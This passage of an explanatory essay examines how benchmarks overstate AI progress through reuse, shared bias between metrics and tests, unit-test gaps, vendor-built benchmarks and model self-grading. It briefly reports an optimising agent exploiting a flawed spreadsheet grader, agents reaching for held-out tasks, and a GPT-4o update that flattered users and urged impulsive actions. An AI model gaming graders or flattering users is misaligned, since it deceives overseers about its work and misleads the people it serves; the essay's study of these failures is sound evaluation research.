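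The Ladder reports a new score only when a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. With a 1-point margin, this can happen only about a hundred times between 0% and 100%, and every other submission returns the previous best score. Far fewer sequences of feedback are possible than with exact scores, which limits the number of systems the error bound must cover. With a suitable margin, the error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test examples, so the bound grows very slowly with k. The guarantee covers only the best score at each point, and participants learn little about submissions that fail to improve on it.

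A practical version of the Ladder sets the required margin of improvement automatically, at about one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. When Blum and Hardt adapted their attack to this version, the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would produce among the same number of random answer sheets. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were very close to Kaggle's own, though that competition had shown little overfitting to begin with.

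*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that lets participants severely overfit a Ladder leaderboard when the sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A developer who ran twenty searches in parallel, each with its own best score, would presumably need more test items too.

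### How much reuse has distorted real benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-classification benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. They drew images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions and tested models from across the decade. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. The new ImageNet test had 10,000 images, so chance could account for only about 1 point of the drop.

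The pattern across models suggests that years of tuning on the old tests did not cause the drop in accuracy on the new ones. Such tuning should have made the newest models lose the most, but they generally lost less than the older ones, and the ranking of models barely changed. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new test for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse of the old tests could still have caused a similar drop for every model, which their comparison would not detect.

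They attribute most of the drop to small differences in how people selected the images. Crowd workers had looked at candidate images for each class and picked those that belonged to it. From the same candidates, Recht and colleagues assembled three versions of the new ImageNet test that differed in how often workers had picked the images:

| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
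|---|---|---|
| Match the original test's rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Require at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the most-picked images | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers had also reviewed all three versions by hand and removed wrongly labelled images. Even so, the choice of rule changed the average by about 14 points, roughly the full range of accuracy among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet, an influential early model. This choice, which most readers of a benchmark score never hear about, affected scores more than a decade of reuse appears to have done.

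Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner test because their public and private scores normally come from a random division of one test set, so a difference in difficulty is less likely to explain a gap between them. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) covers 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Participants saw their public scores throughout a competition but learned their private scores only when it ended, so systematic overfitting through reuse should have made the public scores higher than the private ones.

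Public and private scores stayed close in 33 of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy. In the exception, the data had not been divided properly. Two more competitions showed substantial gaps among the top 10% of submissions. One had a public test of only 90 items, and the other had about 4,000 items from just seven people. Repeated measurements of the same people are not independent, so the second test was effectively much smaller than its item count suggests.

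Elsewhere the effects were small, typically less than 1 point of accuracy. Some overfitting probably occurred. In the four competitions that Roelofs and colleagues examined in most detail, the top submissions, which had adapted most to the public score, most often had larger gaps between public and private scores than their model of chance predicted. But the model treated submissions as independent when many were probably similar, and with test sets of this size even a tiny gap is statistically significant. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a more recent study of the platform, also finds that public and private scores generally move together, though both can vary considerably.

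Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why researchers may have avoided the worst case. Researchers may have behaved somewhat like the Ladder, paying attention only to clear improvements, and standard training methods may produce a limited range of models, none of which resembles a majority vote among random answer sheets. Neither would protect a developer whose search acts on every small change in a score. The evidence comes from image classifiers and prediction contests, so it is only an indirect guide to language-model leaderboards, but it does suggest that ordinary reuse of a large test is less damaging than the worst case in theory.

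### Where the guarantees stop

These results all concern A_D, the expected score on the benchmark's kind of question under its own scorer, and not target quality. If graders reward length, A_D is the rate at which they would approve the system's answers, and a larger hidden test only estimates that rate more precisely.

Neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder would detect a judge's bias towards long answers. Suppose the same judge marks the training questions and the holdout, and the assistant has learned to write long answers. Its score rises on both sets, so the gap between them stays small and Thresholdout reports the training score. The Ladder publishes the improvement because it is large and appears across many questions. Both programs would be working correctly, since the higher score does generalise to new questions. Kaggle's private scores have the same limit, because they come from the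 same data and scoring rule as the public ones.

In EvoSkill v2, the program that runs the system fixes the split between training, validation and test tasks before the optimising agent writes its first instruction, and the held-out tasks stay isolated even if the agent tries to reach them. Huang and colleagues claim only that a score obtained this way did not come from reading held-out answers. They warn that if the grader is flawed, the agent may still learn to do something the user never wanted, however well the isolation works.

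One example is the spreadsheet grader that did not recalculate formulas. An earlier version of the system exploited this defect. That version may not have had the same isolation, but stricter isolation would not necessarily have prevented the exploit, because the agent could have found the defect from training tasks and their scores, which any optimiser must receive. Hoeffding's inequality would still have held, with A_D as the expected pass rate under the defective grader.

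Even after the grader was repaired, some of the benchmark's reference workbooks contained saved values that didn't match a fresh recalculation of their own formulas. For this and other reasons, Huang and colleagues removed 79 of the 297 tasks before dividing up the rest. Keeping the tasks secret would not have corrected the grader or the answer key.

### Why a rebuilt test does not settle the matter

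Rebuilding a benchmark from scratch and checking whether the gains survive is the right way to test for leakage and adaptive reuse, and Recht and colleagues' work is the example to follow. They kept the image sources, instructions and labelling format as close to the originals as they could, because any change would have made a drop in accuracy harder to interpret. But this also preserves any bias in the original procedure. If the instructions lead labellers to reward the wrong thing, new labellers with the same instructions will probably reward it too, and the models will keep their ranking on the new test. A stable ranking is therefore good evidence against overfitting through reuse but weak evidence against shared bias.

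ImageNet's standard scoring, for example, accepts one class per image, even though the labelling instructions told workers to pick images regardless of other objects in the scene. A model that correctly names one of those other objects can therefore be marked wrong. The rebuilt test kept this scoring, so it needed relabelling too. To evaluate such images sensibly, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, used trained annotators to assign multi-class labels to 40,000 images from the original and rebuilt tests.

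Shankar and colleagues also measured the accuracy of five trained people on the same task. On the 590 object classes, human accuracy was 4% higher than the best model's on the original test and 11% higher on the rebuilt one. The wider gap suggests that the rebuilt test exposed a weakness of the models and was not simply harder for everyone, which the models' ranking alone could not show.

A developer who suspects shared bias has to change part of the procedure, such as the labellers, the instructions or the scoring rule. This makes the result harder to interpret, since changing only the selection rule moved the same models' ImageNet accuracy by 14 points. A lower score on the altered test could mean that the original was biased or only that the new questions are harder. To tell which, the developer needs to know what choices the original builders made and which answers those choices favoured.

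## How people build the metric's bias into a benchmark

The people who build a benchmark decide what to test, which questions to keep, how to score the answers, who does the writing and labelling, which results to report and when to retire the test. Any of these decisions can bring the in-loop metric's bias into the benchmark, even if nobody leaks a question or means to favour the system. In the customer-service example, the company's staff have spent months reading answers that the judge rated highly, so they have come to expect good answers to be long.

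### What to test

The company begins by listing completeness, courtesy and clarity as the qualities it wants to test. Everyone has watched these improve, but nobody thinks to test whether the assistant admits what it doesn't know. As a result, the finished benchmark contains no question for which a short, uncertain answer is right.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a comparable failure in detail. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

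The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model offline on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, among other things. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive results and launched the model anyway, which it later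 called the wrong decision.

The user trial looks like a case of shared bias. The training process could not have seen these users' judgments in advance, so nothing leaked. But OpenAI evaluates such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, both the reward signal and the trial will overrate a sycophantic model. The trials also use side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which might share the bias because people may prefer and return to a model that flatters them.

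The offline tests failed mainly because OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. A mathematics test can measure mathematical ability accurately without measuring flattery. Such a gap becomes shared bias when people read the test as a measure of overall quality, because a test of general usefulness that ignores flattery will overrate a flattering model, much as user ratings do. OpenAI's account doesn't include the scores or explain how it graded the offline tests, so it doesn't show how much each fault contributed.

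OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and committing to block launches over qualitative concerns even when user trials look good. The new evaluations fill the gap, though they would have had the same bias if OpenAI had graded them with user ratings. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the testers' impressions. He is probably right about this launch. But OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier models that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to judge how much weight their unease deserved at the time.

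### Which questions and benchmarks to keep

Suppose the company has collected 500 questions, each with a long answer and a short one. The long answer is better on 350 questions and the short one on the other 150. The judge always prefers the long answer. The graders don't share this bias and choose the better answer 90% of the time, whatever its length.

The company now cleans the benchmark by dropping every question on which the graders and the judge disagree, assuming that disagreement suggests a bad label. The graders chose the long answer on 330 questions, correctly on 315 and mistakenly on 15, and only those 330 remain. A system that always gives the long answer is right on 70% of the original questions. It would have scored 66% on the full benchmark, but it scores 100% on the cleaned one.

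The cleaning removes all 135 questions on which the graders were right and the judge was wrong. An audit of the labels would not expose the problem, because the cleaning also removes 35 of the graders' 50 mistakes, which raises the share of correct labels from 90% to 95%.

A company can make the same mistake with whole benchmarks. In the Gaussian model, let quality and the metric's error both have variance 1, and suppose the company must choose between two benchmarks. Benchmark A has an error variance of 1, and its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the metric's. Benchmark B has an error variance of only 0.25, and its errors are independent of the metric's. The company validates each benchmark by its correlation with the metric:

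Corr(M, H) = (1 + Cov(E_M, E_H)) / √(Var(M) · Var(H)).

For A this is 1.8/√(2 × 2) = 0.90, and for B it is 1/√(2 × 1.25) = 0.63. The company cannot observe the correlation with true quality, which is 1/√Var(H).

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance | 1 | 0.25 |
| Correlation of its errors with the metric's | 0.8 | 0 |
| Correlation with the metric | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Correlation with quality | 0.71 | 0.89 |
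| Gain shown for the best of 100 candidates (true gain 1.77) | 3.19 | 1.77 |

The company keeps A, the worse benchmark. When it later uses the metric to pick the best of 100 candidates, the metric shows a gain of 3.55 and A shows 3.19, so A appears to confirm most of the gain. The true gain is 1.77, which B would have shown. A would win the comparison even with a weaker shared error, as long as the correlation between its errors and the metric's is above about 0.27.

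#### When validation by agreement works

Agreement is a good test of a benchmark when the reference is an anchor, an outside measure whose errors are independent of the benchmark's. In the Gaussian model, the correlation between an anchor R and a benchmark H is then

Corr(R, H) = Corr(R, Q) · Corr(Q, H).

The first factor is the same for every benchmark being compared, so the benchmark that agrees best with the anchor also follows quality best. The anchor doesn't have to be very accurate. If its error variance is 4, four times the metric's, its correlation is 0.32 with benchmark A and 0.40 with B. Although both correlations are low, they rank the benchmarks correctly given enough data to tell them apart, which a much more accurate metric with shared errors failed to do.

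The customer-service company could therefore look up the contracts behind a few hundred questions and keep whichever benchmark agrees better with them. It would still have to assume that a benchmark that does well on contract questions also does well on complaints or technical faults.

Checking agreement with the metric can also help find benchmarks that are mostly noise. A benchmark with independent errors of variance 9 would have a correlation of only 0.22 with the metric, and the company would be right to reject it. But the correlation can also be low because the metric is wrong where the benchmark is right. To tell which, someone has to look at the questions on which the two disagree. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly note that models that evaluate other models' evaluations can add uncertainty if nobody ties them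 to human judgements or to results on a real task. Human judgements are a good check only if they don't share the judge's bias, as the customer-service graders showed.

### How to score the answers

A scoring rule can introduce the bias even if the questions are well chosen. Suppose the company's rubric lists five facts about refunds and gives a point for each one an answer mentions. A long answer that recites the standard terms gets five points, while an answer that tells the customer to check a particular clause, because the standard terms may not apply, gets one. The benchmark will then reward length even if the grader is careful and has no preference for it.

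Developers use unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and check the results, both to train coding agents and to evaluate them. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, gives a model the code and a description of the problem. According to Epoch AI, it then runs the tests that came with the original human fix, along with existing tests that should still pass. A developer could train an agent on tests from other projects and keep SWE-bench Verified entirely out of training, but neither set of tests would penalise code that works but is hard to maintain.

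METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, first examined this gap on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. In *Research Update* (2025), it reports that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests, which it had not seen, in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's code. The four that had passed the developers' tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four. Problems other than broken core functionality were about as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed, which suggests that the test results were a poor predictor of these problems, although 15 submissions is a very small sample.

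For a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three SWE-bench projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so maintainers' decisions are noisy. METR corrected for this by dividing the AI acceptance rates by 68%. After the correction, the AI acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the automated score on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

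Maintainers rejected some changes over style or project standards, but they also rejected changes that broke other code or failed to solve the problem, so the tests had missed functional errors as well as matters of taste. METR points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a change after review, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

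A lower acceptance rate doesn't by itself mean that unit tests give false gains, since a constant overstatement wouldn't affect comparisons between agents. The evidence that the overstatement varies is weaker. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

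Some evidence suggests that the error differs between models. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete half the time. GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Claude 4 Opus on the automated score, at 39 minutes against 35, but behind on the maintainers' decisions, at 2 minutes against 4. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, but it also found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. A developer who chose between the two on test results could have picked the one whose code maintainers were less willing to accept. The study shows how a benchmark based on unit tests errs, but METR didn't examine how the models were trained, so it remains an inference that training on unit tests produces the same errors.

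### Who writes and labels the test

Having different people build the benchmark may not remove the shared bias. The company could prevent collusion by hiring a second team that has never met the judge's developers, but the new graders might have learned from similar guidelines or share the common belief that a fuller answer shows more care.

Software engineers have tested whether people who work separately make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output, so a mistake in one version does no harm if the others are right. The expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently.

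Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that a common acceptance test would not filter out common mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

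The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, about 127 such inputs would be expected. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, where fewer than one would be expected under independence. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

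About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with the limited precision the program used. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. In their preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart.

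Knight and Leveson acknowledge that some inputs may have been harder than others, and their calculation doesn't separate difficulty from a common misconception. The reason doesn't matter for a system that relies on a majority vote, or for a benchmark. If the benchmark's writers and the metric's developers both go wrong on the hard cases, the benchmark will confirm the metric's mistakes there.

#### The dispute over the experiment

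Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the experiment's programming process had been casual and its programs inadequately tested, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own six-version experiment, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

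In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments for which failure rates were available. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because programs can fail on the same input through faults that look unrelated. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines this pattern in more detail. The UCLA group had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict.

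The best reply to the charge of careless programming came from a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 versions of a program by a method close to the one the critics recommended. According to Knight and Leveson, that project also found that the versions did not fail independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in the analysis, and he and Knight both co-wrote the published paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

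The critics had a stronger objection about scale. The programs were short, students wrote them, and the experiment covered a single problem. Knight and Leveson had said in the original paper that the result might not extend to other programs, and that they were not claiming N-version programming doesn't work. Their reply supports this more moderate reading. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while a majority vote among three failed on about 40, so voting removed most failures. But a majority vote among three independent programs with the same failure rates would have failed on only about one input per million, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk roughly 40-fold.

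A second team is therefore worth having, but its errors may not be independent of the first team's, even if the two teams never met. Knight and Leveson argue in their reply that if programmers are likely to make a certain mistake, the people who construct the test data are likely to make it too, and this applies directly to benchmarks. They cite a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind simultaneous failures. In their original paper, they had also suggested that ordinary testing tends to catch the mistakes peculiar to one program and leave the common ones. If the same happens when developers carefully debug a metric and a benchmark, a disproportionate number of the remaining errors will be ones the two share. Interest in N-version programming has revived now that language models can write many versions cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability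 via N-version programming?* (2026) describes.

#### Firms that sell both training tasks and benchmarks

In AI development, the metric and the benchmark sometimes come from the same company. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about the market for training environments, which are simulated workplaces or code projects with tasks and automatic graders. Data firms such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing now sell these environments, and AI developers can use the same one for training or as a benchmark. An employee of one firm that builds them estimated that requests for training were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. Firms also sell some environments to several developers, so one firm's idea of a good answer could influence several competing models.

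Mercor says in *Frontier data for frontier AI* that it develops benchmarks, evaluation environments and human datasets. The web page for its APEX benchmarks, which measure professional work, also invites visitors to buy training data from the team that built the benchmarks. One of them, APEX-Agents, is meant to test whether agents can do complex professional work, using 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law (*APEX-Agents*, 2026).

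*Training frontier knowledge work agents* (Mercor, 2026) reports that training an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, on 1,928 of Mercor's own expert-written tasks raised its success rate on APEX-Agents from 16% to 27%. The training tasks had the same form as the benchmark's but shared none of its prompts or simulated companies, and Mercor concludes that there was no contamination. However, Mercor had compared training settings for a smaller model on the same 480 benchmark tasks and used the best combination for the larger one, so the benchmark was not completely isolated. Mercor tried few enough settings that this reuse probably accounts for only a small part of the 11-point gain.

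Training tasks and a test can share a bias, even with separate prompts, when one firm recruits the experts and sets the grading standards for both. If Mercor's experts valued thoroughness more than clients do, training would teach the model to be thorough, and the benchmark would reward it. There is no evidence that this happened. Mercor also reports gains on Terminal-Bench 2.1, another team's benchmark of command-line work. These gains are hard to explain by the preferences of Mercor's experts, and they support a general improvement in working with tools. Scores on HLE and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning, did not change by more than the margin of error, but Mercor ran those tests to check that the model had not got worse, and better office work need not improve them. To find out how much of the 11 points reflects better professional work, someone would need to ask bankers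 or lawyers with no connection to Mercor to assess the model's output, or measure whether their clients were better served.

### Which results to report and when to retire a benchmark

A team with several benchmarks can introduce the bias after testing, by choosing which results to report. If the customer-service company ran benchmarks A and B on its new assistant, it would find a gain of 3.19 on A and 1.77 on B. It might announce A's result because it is clearer and agrees with the metric, and leave out B's because it considers B a less sensitive test. Both scores would be genuine, but readers would see only the one from the benchmark that shares the metric's errors.

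Retiring a benchmark is harder to judge, because there are good reasons to stop using an old test. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning the best systems' scores were too close together to distinguish the systems well. They caution that saturation does not prove a benchmark invalid and can occur well below a perfect score.

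Suppose the company has an old set of questions that each need a one-line answer. The assistant's score on them has stayed at 70% for a year, while its scores on questions that call for an explanation have kept rising. The company retires the old set because it no longer separates one version from the next. That would be reasonable if the score were 98%, since there would be little left to measure. But the assistant still gets nearly a third of the questions wrong, and the flat score may be correct, since the new versions could be writing longer answers without knowing more.

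## Benchmarks written or graded by language models

A language model can write 500 questions to replace a company's retired ones far more cheaply than people can, and it can also grade the answers. Either step can build the model's biases into the benchmark, even if no question leaks. Bias can also enter when a model writes training data for a system and later grades that system's answers. This is harder to see because it starts before anyone builds the benchmark.

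### One model as author and grader

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured the first two routes on machine translation. They used three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4) and four languages that models handle less well than English (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo). For each language, each model wrote 200 texts from a prompt that varied the topic, length and style at random. All three models then translated every text into English.

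The study compares three arrangements. In the first, a model writes the test and MetricX-QE, an unrelated neural network for scoring translations, grades the results. In the second, the model grades translations of texts that people wrote. In the third, it does both. The three translations of each text are ranked by score, with 1 as the best rank. A model's self-bias is its average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks, so a negative number means that it ranks better on its own. When the models did both jobs, Gemini's average rank was 1.222 on its own benchmark and 1.509 and 1.457 on the other two, a self-bias of −0.261.

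| What the model does | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades only, on texts that people wrote | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writes and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

When the three models both wrote and graded the benchmarks, each came first on its own, so a developer using one of these benchmarks to choose among them would have picked the model that built it. Claude came last on the other two models' benchmarks.

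Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. For all three models, self-bias was significantly larger when the model both wrote and graded the benchmark than when it only wrote it. But for Gemini and GPT, self-bias was larger still when the model only graded. The grading-only figures come from different texts, so the researchers don't treat them as directly comparable. The results therefore show that grading adds to the bias from writing, but it is much less clear whether writing adds to the bias from grading.

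The measure also uses the other two models' rankings as a stand-in for true quality, and those models have biases of their own. Suppose the three models are equally good and never tie, and Gemini's and GPT's benchmarks always rank their own model first and split the other two ranks evenly. Claude then averages 2.5 on both. If Claude's own benchmark is fair, Claude averages 2 there, and the formula gives it a self-bias of −0.5. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework measures relative self-preference and that human rankings would be a more reliable reference. At most one of the three benchmarks can have picked the right winner, but we can't tell which from the figures.

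Human scores allow a cleaner comparison, at least for grading. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) collected nine models' answers to 596 prompts and had three trained people rate each answer. They estimated whether each model, acting as a judge, scored its own answers higher than the human ratings would predict. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and both also favoured answers from other models in their own families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. To correct for this bias, a developer would have to measure it for the particular judge.

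### Why a model does well on its own texts

Part of the explanation is that a model writing a test can avoid what it can't do. In the main experiment, the models wrote each text together with a reference translation, though the graders never used the reference. When the models wrote the text alone, translation quality fell. Gemini's MetricX error score for Bemba, for example, rose from 2.7 to 8.5. Writing the two together apparently steers a model towards text that it can translate.

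Self-bias persisted without the references, however, so Xu and colleagues propose a second cause. They suggest that a model that is weak in a language reuses a narrow set of phrases and patterns, and that it handles these patterns better than other models do. Consistent with this, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, even across topics.

Some of the texts broke down into repetition. About 22% of Gemini's contained ten or more repeated four-word sequences, as did 6% of GPT's and none of Claude's. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeats a single word dozens of times, but Gemini's translation simply ends with "various other activities". When the models translated Gemini's broken Bemba texts, the repetition remained in 81% of Gemini's translations, 87% of GPT's and 95% of Claude's. These differences are modest and come from a small number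 of texts. Claude had the largest self-bias when it both wrote and graded, even though none of its texts broke down, so broken text can explain only part of the effect.

If narrow texts cause the bias, more varied ones should reduce it. The researchers compared the 50 texts by each model that most resembled its other texts with the 50 that least resembled them. With MetricX grading, self-bias shrank from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT, and from −0.205 to slightly above zero for Claude. When the models also did the grading, Gemini's bias still fell from −0.400 to −0.250, but Claude's fell only from −0.685 to −0.600 and GPT's hardly changed. This is to be expected, because filtering the texts does not change the grader.

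Self-bias was much weaker, at most 0.15 in either direction, when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. Xu and colleagues also tried open-ended chat prompts, where Gemini's self-bias was almost zero in English and −0.385 in Bemba. They attribute the difference to proficiency, though GPT's bias stayed close to −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba. The three models mostly agreed when they ranked much weaker open models, but this agreement is little help in an optimisation loop, where the developer usually compares two versions of similar quality.

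### Wrong answers in the key

For questions with definite answers, researchers can replace the peer ranking with a benchmark that people made. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, then compared the results with those on two human-made benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro. Because the tests differ in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on the human-made one. It averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. With the average self-bias, a model that was average on MATH would score about 10% above average on its own mathematics test.

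Yuan and colleagues then tested three causes one at a time:

| What came from the model | Self-bias in mathematics | Self-bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| The choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The answer key to human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The parts sum to more than the whole, so they must overlap, but the answer key clearly matters most. A model tends to repeat the mistakes it made in writing the key when it takes the test, and those mistakes are then marked correct. To isolate the choice of questions, the researchers needed people to reword and answer them, but used OpenAI's o3-mini instead. This is an awkward substitute because two of the seven models were also OpenAI's.

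Their remedy has the models pool their lists of topics, rephrase one another's questions, and review their own answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. A program then mixes the resulting tests, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the mixture. Across three tasks and two methods of writing tests, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with scores on human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Most of the drop in self-bias came from mixing. With the main method of writing mathematics tests, the earlier steps reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100, unweighted mixing then reduced it to 0.022, and adding the weights reduced it to 0.014.

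Mixing dilutes an error peculiar to one model but not one that all the models make. A shared error would not show up in the self-bias figure, which compares each model with the others, because a flaw that raised every model's score in proportion would cancel out. The weights could even favour such a flaw, since they increase with agreement with the group, much as the customer-service company kept benchmark A because it agreed with the metric. The improved correlation with human-made benchmarks is therefore better evidence for the method than the near-zero self-bias. The human-made benchmarks are also an imperfect reference, because Yuan and colleagues found signs that some of the models had trained on them.

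### When the judge supplied the training data

Developers often train a smaller model on answers that a larger one wrote. If the larger model or a relative of it later judges the smaller one, the judge may reward habits that the smaller model learned from the larger one. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways the model that wrote the data and the judge can be related. They may be the same model, one may descend from the other through further training or training on its outputs, or they may belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

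In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of a small model, the student, on each set of answers. The students started from versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B that had not been trained to follow instructions, so that they would not already have another model's style. Each large model then compared pairs of students on two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

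The preference leakage score compares each judge's win rate for its own student with the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The difference is divided by that average. For example, if each student wins 60% of the time under its own judge and 40% under the other, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score averaged 23.6% with the Mistral students and 27.9% with the Qwen students. A pair of judges would score 23.6% if each gave its own student about 62% of the wins and the other judge gave that student 38%. The Llama and Gemini pair scored 16.4% with the Mistral students and 21.9% with the Qwen students, while the GPT-4o and Llama pair scored −0.1% and 1.7%. GPT-4o and Llama may have scored near zero because neither favoured its own student, or because they have the same tastes, since the score measures only how differently two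 judges treat the same answers.

The bias weakened as the relationship became more distant, in experiments with the Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini families:

| Relationship between the data's author and the judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The author learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
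| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score also depended on how the student learned. It was 5.2% when the student learned only from the large model's choices between pairs of answers, and −2.7% when the student saw a few of the large model's answers in its prompt. Mixing in other data reduced the bias roughly in proportion, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, so hiding the author's name would not remove the bias. A small classifier trained to identify the student was right 82% of the time, so the answers did carry recognisable traits. Li and colleagues also had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning. The score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, but that for Llama and Gemini fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%. The bias was weakest on mathematical questions and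 stronger on writing and programming, where more than one answer can be good.

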